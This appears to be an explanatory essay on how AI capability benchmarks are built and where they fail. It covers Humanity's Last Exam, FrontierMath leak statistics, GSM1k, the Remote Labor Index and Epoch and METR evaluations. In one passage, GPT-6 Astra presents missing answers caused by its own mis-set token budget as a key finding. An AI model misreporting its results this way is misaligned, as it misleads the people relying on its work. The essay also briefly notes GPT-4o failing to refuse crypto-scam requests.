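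The organisers consider their disagreement rate normal for a machine-learning benchmark. That is somewhat reassuring to a reader who wants a rough average, but very little help to someone searching for counterexamples, because a failure picked at random from the exam becomes less trustworthy as models improve. Suppose that 15% of the answer keys are wrong and that a model never matches them. About one in six of its failures is then false if it scores 8%, three in ten if it scores 50%, and three in four if it scores 80%.

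### Letting a model propose the tasks

Recruiting 1,000 specialists is slow, and a language model can write thousands of questions in a day, but the answer key is again the hard part. If the model that writes a question also has to answer it unaided, the test can contain few questions beyond that model's ability.

Researchers get around this by giving the question-writer an advantage that the tested models lack. A program can create a factoring problem by multiplying two large prime numbers, or a puzzle by scrambling a solved one. A question-writer can also work from a reference text while the tested models answer from memory. In each case, a trusted procedure supplies the answer, and the question can be much harder to solve than it was to make.

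Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues (2024) built such a search in *AutoBencher*. GPT-4 proposed topics and wrote a few questions on each. It used Wikipedia articles for factual questions and ran Python code for mathematics. For questions in other languages, it wrote the questions and answers in English and then translated them. The tested models answered without this help. GPT-4 then used their scores to propose more promising topics.

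The search had three goals. Difficulty was the error rate of the best tested model:

> difficulty = 1 − (highest accuracy among the tested models).

Novelty measured how poorly the models' results on existing benchmarks predicted their results on the new one. The topics also had to be ones that people care about, because a search for questions that were only hard and novel would soon return mostly obscure trivia.

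The models made 22% more errors on the resulting tests than on existing benchmarks. The tests exposed gaps in Gemini Pro's knowledge of the Permian extinction, which wiped out most marine species about 252 million years ago, and of Fordism, Henry Ford's system of mass production. Few human examiners would have thought to test both topics. In a separate search for unsafe behaviour, GPT-4o failed to refuse some harmful requests about cryptocurrency scams. People checked the quality of the generated questions, including whether the answers were right. Developers have long since replaced all these models, so the findings don't describe current ones, but later searches use much the same loop.

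Cong Lu, Shengran Hu and Jeff Clune (2025) gave the proposer more freedom in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*. One model acts as a "scientist" and generates whole tasks, with instructions and a scoring method. Another model, or a copy of the same one, attempts them. The scientist is given the results and proposes new tasks that differ from the earlier ones. The researchers ran the method on models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families and grouped the thousands of tasks it produced into dozens of areas of strength and weakness. They also surveyed people, whose judgments mostly agreed with the automatic scores.

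Even when overall agreement is high, a few scoring errors can make up a large share of the reported failures, as a few wrong answer keys can in an exam. If the automatic scoring wrongly fails 3% of tasks, and the model really fails a tenth of the rest, then about a quarter of the reported failures are false. People checking the method should therefore sample the reported failures separately. False successes are harder to catch. A scientist model that misreads clocks may mark another model's identical misreading as correct, so the search can miss a weakness that both models share. Trusted procedures such as running code avoid this, but they exist only for some kinds of task, and a search that relies on them covers only those kinds.

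### METR's test of models as test designers

In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gave public models a less structured version of this job as one task in a study of abilities that could speed up AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. METR employees considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review.

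Even if that second-hand account is accurate, it does not show that models are bad at finding each other's failures. A test can be valid, new and difficult but useless to METR because it costs too much to run or measures something nobody needs to know. In the two earlier projects, researchers had decided what counted as a good task, and a program could measure much of it, whereas METR's models had to judge for themselves what was worth testing. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, another METR task that relied heavily on judgment. Comparing the models with people on proposing tests would require knowing what share of their colleagues' first proposals the same employees would call useful, which is probably well below 100%.

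### What a score on a filtered test measures

Critics of adversarial filtering say that it measures how much a system differs from the filter models, not how able it is in a domain. The example of the two models that both average 66% shows how this happens. *What Will It Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) also objects that if testers discard every question current models can answer, they can't check whether a new model can still answer them. A system could lose basic abilities while its score on the filtered test rises.

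This makes the rise from 8% to around 50% on Humanity's Last Exam hard to interpret. Models certainly became more capable in that period. But the filter models all date from 2024, and any later model that made different mistakes would have shown some of the gain even if it were no more capable. Nguyen told Texas A&M that the exam is one of the "clearest assessments of the gap between AI and human intelligence," and that the gap remains wide. The exam results cannot support that claim, because the organisers never measured how people score. No individual could answer half of the questions across all those subjects, so a model at 50% is ahead of any one person but behind the combined specialists.

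Graded marking, like filtering, can get more information out of a test that models have begun to saturate. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, re-scored published results from eight benchmarks for AI agents and traced much of the saturation to pass-or-fail marking. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, neighbouring agents in the top ten differ by less than the errors in the benchmark's own tests. On ALE-Bench, the top ten tie when marked only on whether they beat the median human, but their contest scores separate them. Hu recommends graded marks on the existing tasks over a harder set of tasks. Graded marks help with ranking models but not with testing a universal claim.

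Defenders of filtering can fairly reply that one valid failure refutes a claim of universal capability, no matter how the tester found it. That justifies using individual questions as counterexamples, but not the exam's score. To use the exam against a claim about a current model, a tester has to choose particular questions, confirm their answers independently, and run that model on them several times. The 668 questions that Zhai and colleagues approved unchanged are a sensible place to start.

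Even a confirmed failure counts only against some claims. A model that cannot translate a Palmyrene tombstone is a counterexample to the claim that AI matches the best specialists in every academic field, but not to the claim that AI can do whatever an ordinary adult can, because hardly any adult can read Palmyrene. Similarly, *Humanity's Last Exam* cautions that high accuracy on the exam would show expert performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself indicate AGI or the ability to do research independently.

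## FrontierMath: who holds the questions and answers

A wrong answer key makes a model look weaker than it is, while a leaked key makes it look stronger and can hide real failures. This second concern arose over FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, in January 2025, when many of the mathematicians who had written it learned that OpenAI had paid for the work and could see most of the problems and solutions.

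Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, runs FrontierMath. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson announced the benchmark in *FrontierMath* on November 8, 2024, as a set of hundreds of original problems from the major branches of modern mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the first three tiers range from undergraduate problems to ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. The original version had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 50 in Tier 4, and Epoch made 12 of the 350 public.

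A model answers by writing a short Python function that returns the result, often a whole number, and a computer checks it. This makes marking easy and objective, but it tests only the answer, not the argument behind it. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that models solved two problems written by Jay Pantone, a combinatorics researcher, using numerical shortcuts he had not intended.

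### What OpenAI could see

OpenAI commissioned the first 300 problems and owns them. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch needed permission from OpenAI to disclose OpenAI's involvement. Epoch asked before the November announcement but got permission only ahead of the December launch of OpenAI's o3 model. It then named OpenAI in its paper but didn't mention that OpenAI owned the problems and could read them.

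The contract did allow Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but many never heard this. Contributors had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

Epoch replied to a complaint on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, and conceded that it should have insisted on being open with contributors. It also disclosed a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems. OpenAI gave a broader assurance that it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. The difference matters because a company can benefit from a test without training on it, for example by using scores to choose between versions of a model.

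Epoch's remedy was to hold out about 50 problems and give OpenAI only the statements, not the solutions. The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that this was not a test on problems nobody at OpenAI had seen. He was right that it offers weaker protection than withholding the questions too, because anyone who has a question can pay a mathematician to solve it or train a model on similar ones.

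Epoch later protected part of Tier 4 more strictly. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the division of the private problems in the original version:

| Part | Private problems | OpenAI has statement and solution | OpenAI has statement only | OpenAI has neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 237 | 53 | 0 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 0 | 20 |

Even the 20 problems in the last column are not perfectly secure, because Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website. The questions passed through OpenAI's servers, so their secrecy then depended on how OpenAI handles users' data.

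### Two scores for o3

When OpenAI presented o3 in December 2024, its research chief, Mark Chen, said that the model had scored over 25% on FrontierMath with "aggressive test-time compute settings," which used a lot of computation per question. No other model had scored above about 2%. In April 2025, Epoch tested the publicly released version of o3, which scored about 10%.

The two tests used different problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that OpenAI used a version with 180 problems and Epoch one with 290. A quarter of 180 is 45, so if the larger set contained those 180 problems and o3 failed the other 110, it would still have scored 45 out of 290, or 16%. Even if the 45 included all ten problems that Epoch made public, the score would have been 12%. The choice of problems could therefore explain much of the drop but probably not all of it.

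Epoch also suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness or more computation. The model was also different. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports that the December score came from a version that used more computing power than the one on sale. Neither organisation appears to have published a run that changes only one of these factors, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

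Many readers suspected a leak instead. If the public o3 had memorised the 237 solutions that OpenAI held, it would have scored about 82%. Its actual score of 10% rules out wholesale memorisation in that model, but not milder help, such as choosing a favourable version for the December announcement.

### How large a gap a hidden set can detect

A held-out set can test for a leak directly. The tester compares the model's score on the open items, which the developer has seen, with its score on hidden items of equal difficulty. A leak raises only the open score. But two sets of questions rarely give identical scores, so the tester also has to ask whether the gap is larger than chance would produce. A standard measure is

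> z = (a − b) / √[p(1 − p)(1/m + 1/n)],

where a is the score on m open items, b is the score on n hidden items, and p is the score on all of them together. If there is no real difference, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about one time in 20.

Suppose each part has 50 items and a model solves 30 of the open ones and 22 of the hidden ones. The gap is 16 percentage points, but z is only 1.6, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 11% of the time. If the model had solved 32 open items, the gap would be 20 points and z would be 2.0.

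With 50 items in each part and scores near 50%, a gap therefore has to reach about 20 points to stand out from chance. A leak that raises scores by 20 points would produce a gap that large only about half the time. A leak would have to raise scores by about 28 points for the tester to detect it four times in five. Detecting a five-point leak that reliably would take nearly 1,600 items in each part.

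Epoch AI has published separate results for three OpenAI models. In the figures for GPT-5 Pro, which come from Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a problem counts as solved if the model got it right in at least one of two runs.

| Model | Part | OpenAI has the solution | OpenAI lacks the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
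| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on those whose solutions it did not have. The margin of error is about 15 points either way, so the result is compatible with no leak and with a leak that raised the score by 25 points. Epoch correctly called the difference statistically insignificant, but this does not show that the two scores are equal.

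In Tier 4, all three models did better on the hidden problems than on the open ones, the opposite of what a leak would cause. Epoch summed up the GPT-5.2 Pro result as "no evidence of over-fitting." But if the open and hidden problems were equally hard, a gap as extreme as that model's would occur by chance less than 3% of the time. The hidden problems are probably easier. If so, a leak could raise the open score considerably and still leave it below the hidden one.

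Testing other companies' models can help separate the effect of access from that of difficulty, since only OpenAI has access to the problems. If Google's or Anthropic's models also score 30 points higher on the hidden part, that gap reflects difficulty, and a tester can subtract it from OpenAI's gap. Epoch has already run several rival models on Tier 4, so it could make this comparison without writing new problems, though 48 problems would give only a rough answer.

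### Astra's 97.6%

On June 12, 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 338 problems, including 43 in Tier 4, of which two are public. Epoch's earlier *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* had estimated that the models of October 2025 would stay below 70% however many times they were rerun. A review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and these errors probably account for some of that ceiling.

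In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the corrected Tier 4, compared with 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 73.2% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% came from the uncorrected version, so the rise to 97.6% partly reflects the corrections.

Neither OpenAI nor Epoch appears to have published Astra's score on the hidden problems alone, but its overall score of 97.6% implies that it missed at most one of them. That score matches 40 of the 41 private problems, and no single run on the 28 or fewer problems that OpenAI can see could produce it. The revision removed seven Tier 4 problems, so if Epoch moved none of the others between the hidden and visible sets, at least 13 hidden problems remain and Astra solved at least 12 of them.

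Leaked solutions therefore cannot account for Astra's success. Fable 5.1's score supports this conclusion, since it is consistent with solving 36 of the 41 problems and Anthropic had no access to the problems or solutions. Earlier tests could still have exposed the hidden questions to OpenAI, but saturation is the larger problem. Astra has only one problem left to solve, so a critic can learn almost nothing from Tier 4 about where it is weak.

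### GSM1k, a freshly written twin

If a test is already public, researchers can write a new one to match it. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). The original test was GSM8k, a set of school word problems that OpenAI published with the answers in 2021. The team had people write about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, and matched them to the old ones by the number of steps and by how often people solved them. With that many questions, if a model scores around 80%, a gap of about three points between its scores on the two tests is unlikely to be due to chance.

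Some models scored lower on the new problems, by up to 13 points in the first version of the paper and 8 in a revised one. Models that could more easily reproduce the text of GSM8k tended to drop more, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop, and even the worst affected could solve many problems they had never seen.

Later in 2024, in *GSM-Symbolic*, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned GSM8k questions into templates and varied the names and numbers. Most models scored lower on the variants. When the researchers added a relevant-sounding but useless remark to a question, accuracy fell by up to 65%. Memorisation can't easily explain so large a fall, because a model that understood the problem would ignore the remark. A model can therefore pass a twin test and still have a weakness that a counterexample search would find.

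Matching the difficulty of two tests is also harder than it looks. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and found that models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. A year later Logan Engstrom and colleagues traced most of the drop to a subtle bias in how the new photographs were chosen. Correcting for it shrank a drop of about 12 points to under 4.

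A twin test also cannot show whether a model has practiced on the test's format. The ARC Prize Foundation guards against such practice by using private games that differ in kind from its public ones.

### Why hidden sets wear out

A hidden set loses value each time a developer sees a score and acts on it. Suppose a company has 20 versions of a model, and each would solve half of all problems like those in the set. On a hidden set of 50 problems, their scores will differ by luck, with a typical deviation of seven percentage points. The best of the 20 will score about 63% on average. If the company releases that version and quotes its score, it overstates the model's ability by about 13 points, even though nobody has seen the questions.

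More detailed feedback makes a test easier to game. On a test of 50 true-or-false questions, a developer who sees only the total score can work out every answer in 51 submissions by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rises or falls. FrontierMath's answers are mostly too hard to guess for this method to work, but choosing the best of many versions of a model can raise the score on any test.

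In *The Reusable Holdout* (2015), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues simulated data in which the right answers were random, so no method could really do better than 50%. An analyst who repeatedly consulted the hidden data to decide which variables to keep got an apparent accuracy of over 60% on that same data.

Their remedy puts a program between the analyst and the hidden set. The program compares the analyst's results on the open and hidden data. If the two are close, it returns only the open result, so the analyst learns nothing new about the hidden items. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden result with random noise added. The hidden set then stays reliable for many more questions, but the scores become less exact, and with only 20 or 50 items the noise would hide most differences that matter.

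In practice, reusing a test has often distorted scores less than the theory allows. In 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues examined more than 100 contests on Kaggle, a website where competitors submit repeatedly against a visible score, and found little sign of overfitting to it. But those contests generally had far more test items than Tier 4 does. The ImageNet study likewise found that the best models on the old test were still the best on the new one. Epoch also limits reuse by running most of the tests itself, usually once for each new model.

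### Problems that nobody has solved

In 2026 Epoch began testing models on unsolved problems from research mathematics, so nobody has answers that could leak. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that each task asks for a specific mathematical object that is hard to find but easy for a program to check. Even in the least notable tier, a problem must be at least ten years old and two independent teams must have worked on it. OpenAI is the only company to have bought access to the checking programs. It can use them to test candidate solutions in bulk, but any solution it finds this way still solves the problem.

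In Epoch's evaluation, GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of the early problems. But in March 2026 Kevin Barreto and Liam Price used the same model to get the first AI solution to one of them, a conjecture about hypergraphs that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019. By July 31 the set had grown to 50 problems and AI had solved three, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

In August a team of three people and Claude found a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a square grid of plus and minus ones, with 668 rows, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Epoch provisionally counted the problem as solved by AI. Other cases were harder to classify, and in September Epoch added a label for problems that people and AI had solved together.

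The set has also changed, which makes it hard to express progress as a percentage. According to the change log in *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI removed Brian's problem in July because, in hindsight, it was not notable enough. It removed two others because the checking programs might have rejected correct solutions. Epoch's rough guess is that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution a program could confirm.

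A newer benchmark avoids that last difficulty. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 open conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. A model has to either prove or disprove each one, so a false conjecture is still a fair task. It must write its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and the four other models resolved none.

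Further attempts with larger budgets brought the number of problems Astra had resolved to five, at a cost of more than $220,000. One was a conjecture about sets of whole numbers, made by Erdős in 1931, which Astra disproved. Astra resolved two of the five in only one of three attempts, so a single failed run is weak evidence of what it can do. Some failures may also be due to the work of writing a proof in Lean rather than a lack of mathematical ideas.

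The success rate depends heavily on who picks the problems. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems given to an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) classifies 63% of the 372 as full solutions, or about 6% of the problems posed. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples to a conjecture. Most of the rest are general proofs, which Epoch's checking programs could not have graded.

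Solving an open problem is good evidence of what an AI model can do, but failing to solve one does not put the model below any human baseline, because no mathematician has solved it either. Unsolved problems are therefore poorly suited to refuting claims about AI capability. A failure becomes a counterexample only if people later solve the problem without AI, and then only for a model tested before they did. Outsiders need the record of failed attempts to find these counterexamples, and Epoch stopped showing those attempts on its website in June 2026.

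## The Remote Labor Index: sampling real work instead of hunting for failures

People designed the tasks in the ARC puzzles, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath to be hard for AI. A tester can instead collect jobs that clients have already paid people to do and count how many of them an AI system can complete. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which also created Humanity's Last Exam, took this approach in the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 240 freelance projects. One project is to build a web game in which players merge falling objects, and another is to produce furniture layouts for an apartment and pictures of its redesigned bathroom.

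### From 64 kinds of work to 23

Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, divides its jobs into 64 categories. The Remote Labor Index first excluded those that did not suit a repeatable test: physical work, teamwork, jobs that involve talking to the client (such as tutoring), and jobs whose results take time to appear (such as improving a website's search ranking). It also left out software that graders could not open in a web browser, and most legal work, because it contains personal information.

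They then advertised for freelancers in each remaining category and hired 358, who had done an average of 89 jobs each. These freelancers supplied 550 past projects at an average price of $41. Each project consists of a brief, the files needed for the job and the finished work, usually with the freelancer's own figures for time and price. After several rounds of review, the researchers kept fewer than half and added about 40 projects that they had commissioned or found online. The final set covers 23 categories. The researchers published only ten projects to limit contamination.

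The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Completion times were similar to those for 275 jobs by randomly chosen Upwork freelancers, so the projects are realistic in size. In other ways the set is not a random sample. The researchers left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those jobs. This adversarial filtering of whole trades lowers the scores, while leaving out teamwork and client contact probably raises them. The researchers also advertised category by category, regardless of how much of each kind of work clients buy, so a trade's share of the index may not match its share of the market.

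### What a reasonable client would accept

Three graders compared each AI deliverable with the professional's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as the commissioned job. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. The researchers first tried detailed checklists for each project, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

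Mazeika and colleagues classified the faults that graders described in about 400 evaluations of the first systems. Poor quality affected 45.6% of deliverables, missing parts 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files 17.6%, and inconsistencies 14.8%. Some deliverables had several faults. One system delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes, and some houses looked different from one picture to the next. The few successes were mostly in sound editing, advertising images, report writing and code for interactive charts.

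Graders agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is limited evidence of accuracy, because when almost all the work is bad, graders can agree by rejecting nearly everything. Two graders who each accepted 2.5% of deliverables at random would agree 95% of the time. The audits are better evidence. The researchers rechecked every accepted deliverable and 50 randomly chosen comparisons, and found no wrongful rejections among the 50. That sample is still consistent with wrongful rejection of up to 5.8% of deliverables, more than twice the best system's score.

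The human baseline also favours the professionals. The researchers kept a project only if the freelancer's work completed it, so people score 100% by construction. Nobody gave the same briefs to a second group of freelancers to see how often they would match the first. The AI systems were also told not to ask questions, although a freelancer with an unclear brief would normally ask the client.

### The rise from 2.5% to 41.3%

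In October 2025 the AI agent Manus had the highest score, completing six of 240 projects, or 2.5%. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed five each. Manus's six projects were worth $1,720 out of a total of $143,991, or 1.2%.

The scores up to Claude Fable 5 in the table come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The last three come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), and Fable 5.2's score was measured at high reasoning effort.

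| Period | System | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Better elicitation explains part of the rise. In the first tests, generating a deliverable cost $2.34 on average, and one of the main set-ups stopped after an hour by default. By mid-2026 the testers allowed up to 24 hours and $50 per project ($150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more) and supplied more than 30 professional programs. They also added a second AI agent to review the work as a demanding client would and send it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety gives no score for an older model in this set-up, so its exact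 contribution is unknown. But Fable 5 scored well over twice as much as GPT-5.5 under broadly similar conditions, so better models must account for a good part of the rise.

The latest score is high enough to test claims that AI can do "most" work. With 240 projects, the margin of error on 41.3% is about six points either way, so even the top of the range is below half. This is evidence that Fable 5.2 does not yet match professionals on most projects of these kinds, and no collection of hand-picked failures could have provided it. But the result depends on what the researchers left out. If writing jobs that AI can already do made up 15% of a wider market, and projects like those in the index made up the rest, the combined success rate would be just over 50%.

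### The cost of human graders

Each evaluation takes 11.4 minutes on average and each project gets three, so grading one system takes about 137 hours. Mazeika and colleagues expected evaluations to take longer, and graders to disagree more, as AI work improved and its flaws became harder to spot. Judging between two AI deliverables was already harder. When graders were asked which was closer to acceptable, or better overall, they agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

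The Center for AI Safety therefore built an automated judge, an AI agent that opens both sets of files and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center set the judge's threshold to match the 3.3% that human graders had given four older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human graders, and Opus 4.8 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. It ranked the models in nearly the right order but greatly overstated how much work the new ones could do.

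One of GPT-5.5's deliverables included an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but GPT-5.5 had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and malformed. A grader has to open the 3D file in the right program to notice this. AI agents are still poor at using such programs, so an automated judge tends to miss failures caused by the same weakness.

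### What a score of 99% can hide

A sample that follows the market estimates how often a system succeeds and weights each kind of work by how much of it people buy. Failure at a common task therefore lowers the score more than failure at an obscure one. But a system can also fail completely at a small occupation with little effect on its score.

Suppose a sample of 1,000 projects includes ten music transcriptions, in which the freelancer writes down the notes of a recording. A system that completes the other 990 projects but fails all ten transcriptions scores 99%. A system that can do every occupation but makes ten unrelated mistakes gets the same score. An employer who doesn't need transcriptions might be equally happy with either. But the first system cannot do a whole occupation, so its failures are much stronger counterexamples to the claim that AI can do any job a person can do remotely.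 Music transcription is a realistic example because the Center for AI Safety lists it among the jobs that are quick for a skilled professional but still beyond current models.

A small random sample can miss an occupation entirely. If an occupation makes up 1% of the market, a random sample of 240 projects will include two or three of its projects on average, and none about 9% of the time. Testers could instead take a fixed number of projects from each occupation and publish a separate score for each. Twenty projects from each of Upwork's 64 categories would make 1,280, and grading one system on them would take about 730 hours at the index's pace. A tester who already suspects that a system can't transcribe music needs only a few recordings to check.

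A random sample would probably also miss rare failures within an occupation, such as one payment in 10,000 going to the wrong account. No sample of online jobs includes work that people don't sell online, such as planning a child's summer, looking after a parent or repairing a roof. A claim about intellectual tasks covers much of the planning and caregiving, though it may exclude the roof repair.

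### Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work

Freelance projects come with a fairly complete brief, whereas much salaried work depends on knowing how an organisation does things. Epoch AI tried to cover this kind of work by testing models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarises the results of these Epoch Automation Reports. Each task has a rubric listing the requirements Epoch would expect an employee's work to meet. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

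A 65% score is still a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected every one of these outputs or sent it back for revision. A model can also score 65% without doing 65% of the difficult part. The models came up with promising research directions, for example, but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. A model can also meet most requirements while almost never meeting all of them. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently 65% of the time, it will meet all ten only 1.3% of the time.

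In one task, Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the token budget, the amount of text the models could produce, so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. Astra had mistaken a flaw in the test settings for a weakness in the models, which is the mistake at the centre of the ARC-AGI-3 dispute. Someone who checked only whether the experiment had run and produced a report might have passed the work.

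Hong and colleagues also removed a basic chart-making task, because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch has partly automated that step in its daily work. Removing it makes sense for a test of what remains to automate, but it lowers the average score. If five tasks average 65%, adding a sixth scored at 100% raises the average to 71%. If solved tasks keep being removed, the average could stay flat for years while models take over one task after another.

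Epoch repeated the test with six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for employees. This is good evidence about Epoch's work, but a research institute's tasks are a small and unusual part of salaried work.

### Long tasks and tasks that need judgment

METR, the evaluation non-profit, measures difficulty by how long a task takes people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, has an AI agent attempt the tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. In a simple form, the curve is

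> chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the length of task on which the agent succeeds half the time. If h is 40 hours and b is 1, the agent succeeds on 91% of four-hour tasks, 50% of 40-hour tasks and 9% of 400-hour tasks.

By early 2026 METR was running out of tasks that were long enough. Ajeya Cotra, who works there, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of the tasks were very long, and the human times for those were more often guessed than measured. In November, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks they estimated would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reported in *AI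 Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a forum user called ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation he tried. But if the human times were systematically off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 either way. An estimated horizon of one 40-hour week could then be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded, and including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

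On METR's usual definition, an AI agent with a time horizon of one week still fails half of the tasks that take a person a week, so such a horizon does not mean that AI can do every week-long job. The measure also works only where longer tasks are harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety found no such pattern in the Remote Labor Index, where success rates stayed level or rose slightly as projects took people longer. Models took minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but they could not playtest a real-time game.

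The models did worse on METR's tasks that rely on judgment, such as designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. Training methods are one likely reason. As Newsroom America notes, reinforcement learning works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check each attempt, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. The Remote Labor Index excludes jobs whose results take time to appear, so even a perfect score would leave much of this weakness untested.

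### Whose trades and whose standards

Critics can object that tests built from real work still depend on their makers' choices. *ShellBench* (2026) describes GDPval, an OpenAI test, as having experts compare AI work with that of professionals in 44 occupations without knowing which is which. Mazeika and colleagues noted in October 2025 that models were close to human level on GDPval, which in their view concentrates on tasks that many professions share, such as writing and searching the web. The best system at the time scored 2.5% on their own index. A company and a critic could therefore have cited different tests as proof of opposite claims about whether AI was ready for professional work.

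Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to make the choice of trades less arbitrary in *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley. They started from the US government's classification of occupations, removed those whose core work is not digital, and grouped the rest into 55 fields. They found that 16 earlier benchmarks together had no tasks in 13 of these fields. More than 250 experts contributed, mainly by uploading past projects that had taken them days or weeks. The benchmark had 1,490 tasks when the paper appeared in June 2026, of which 150 were public and 323 still awaited a final check.

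The Remote Labor Index had considered the same government classification and rejected it, arguing that the descriptions suit long-term jobs and that items such as "Read materials to determine needed actions" are too general to show which kinds of work a test covers. Both choices are defensible, but they weight the same trades differently.

The two teams also disagree about grading. Sun and colleagues wanted a computer to score every task without human judges, so they accepted only work with a checkable result. They would reject "design an RPG game with monsters" (a role-playing game) but accept reproducing an existing game, because a program can compare the copy with the original. This avoids disagreement between graders and makes testing cheaper, but it replaces original design with copying, which is a different skill. It also tends to favour work on which developers can most easily train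 their models.

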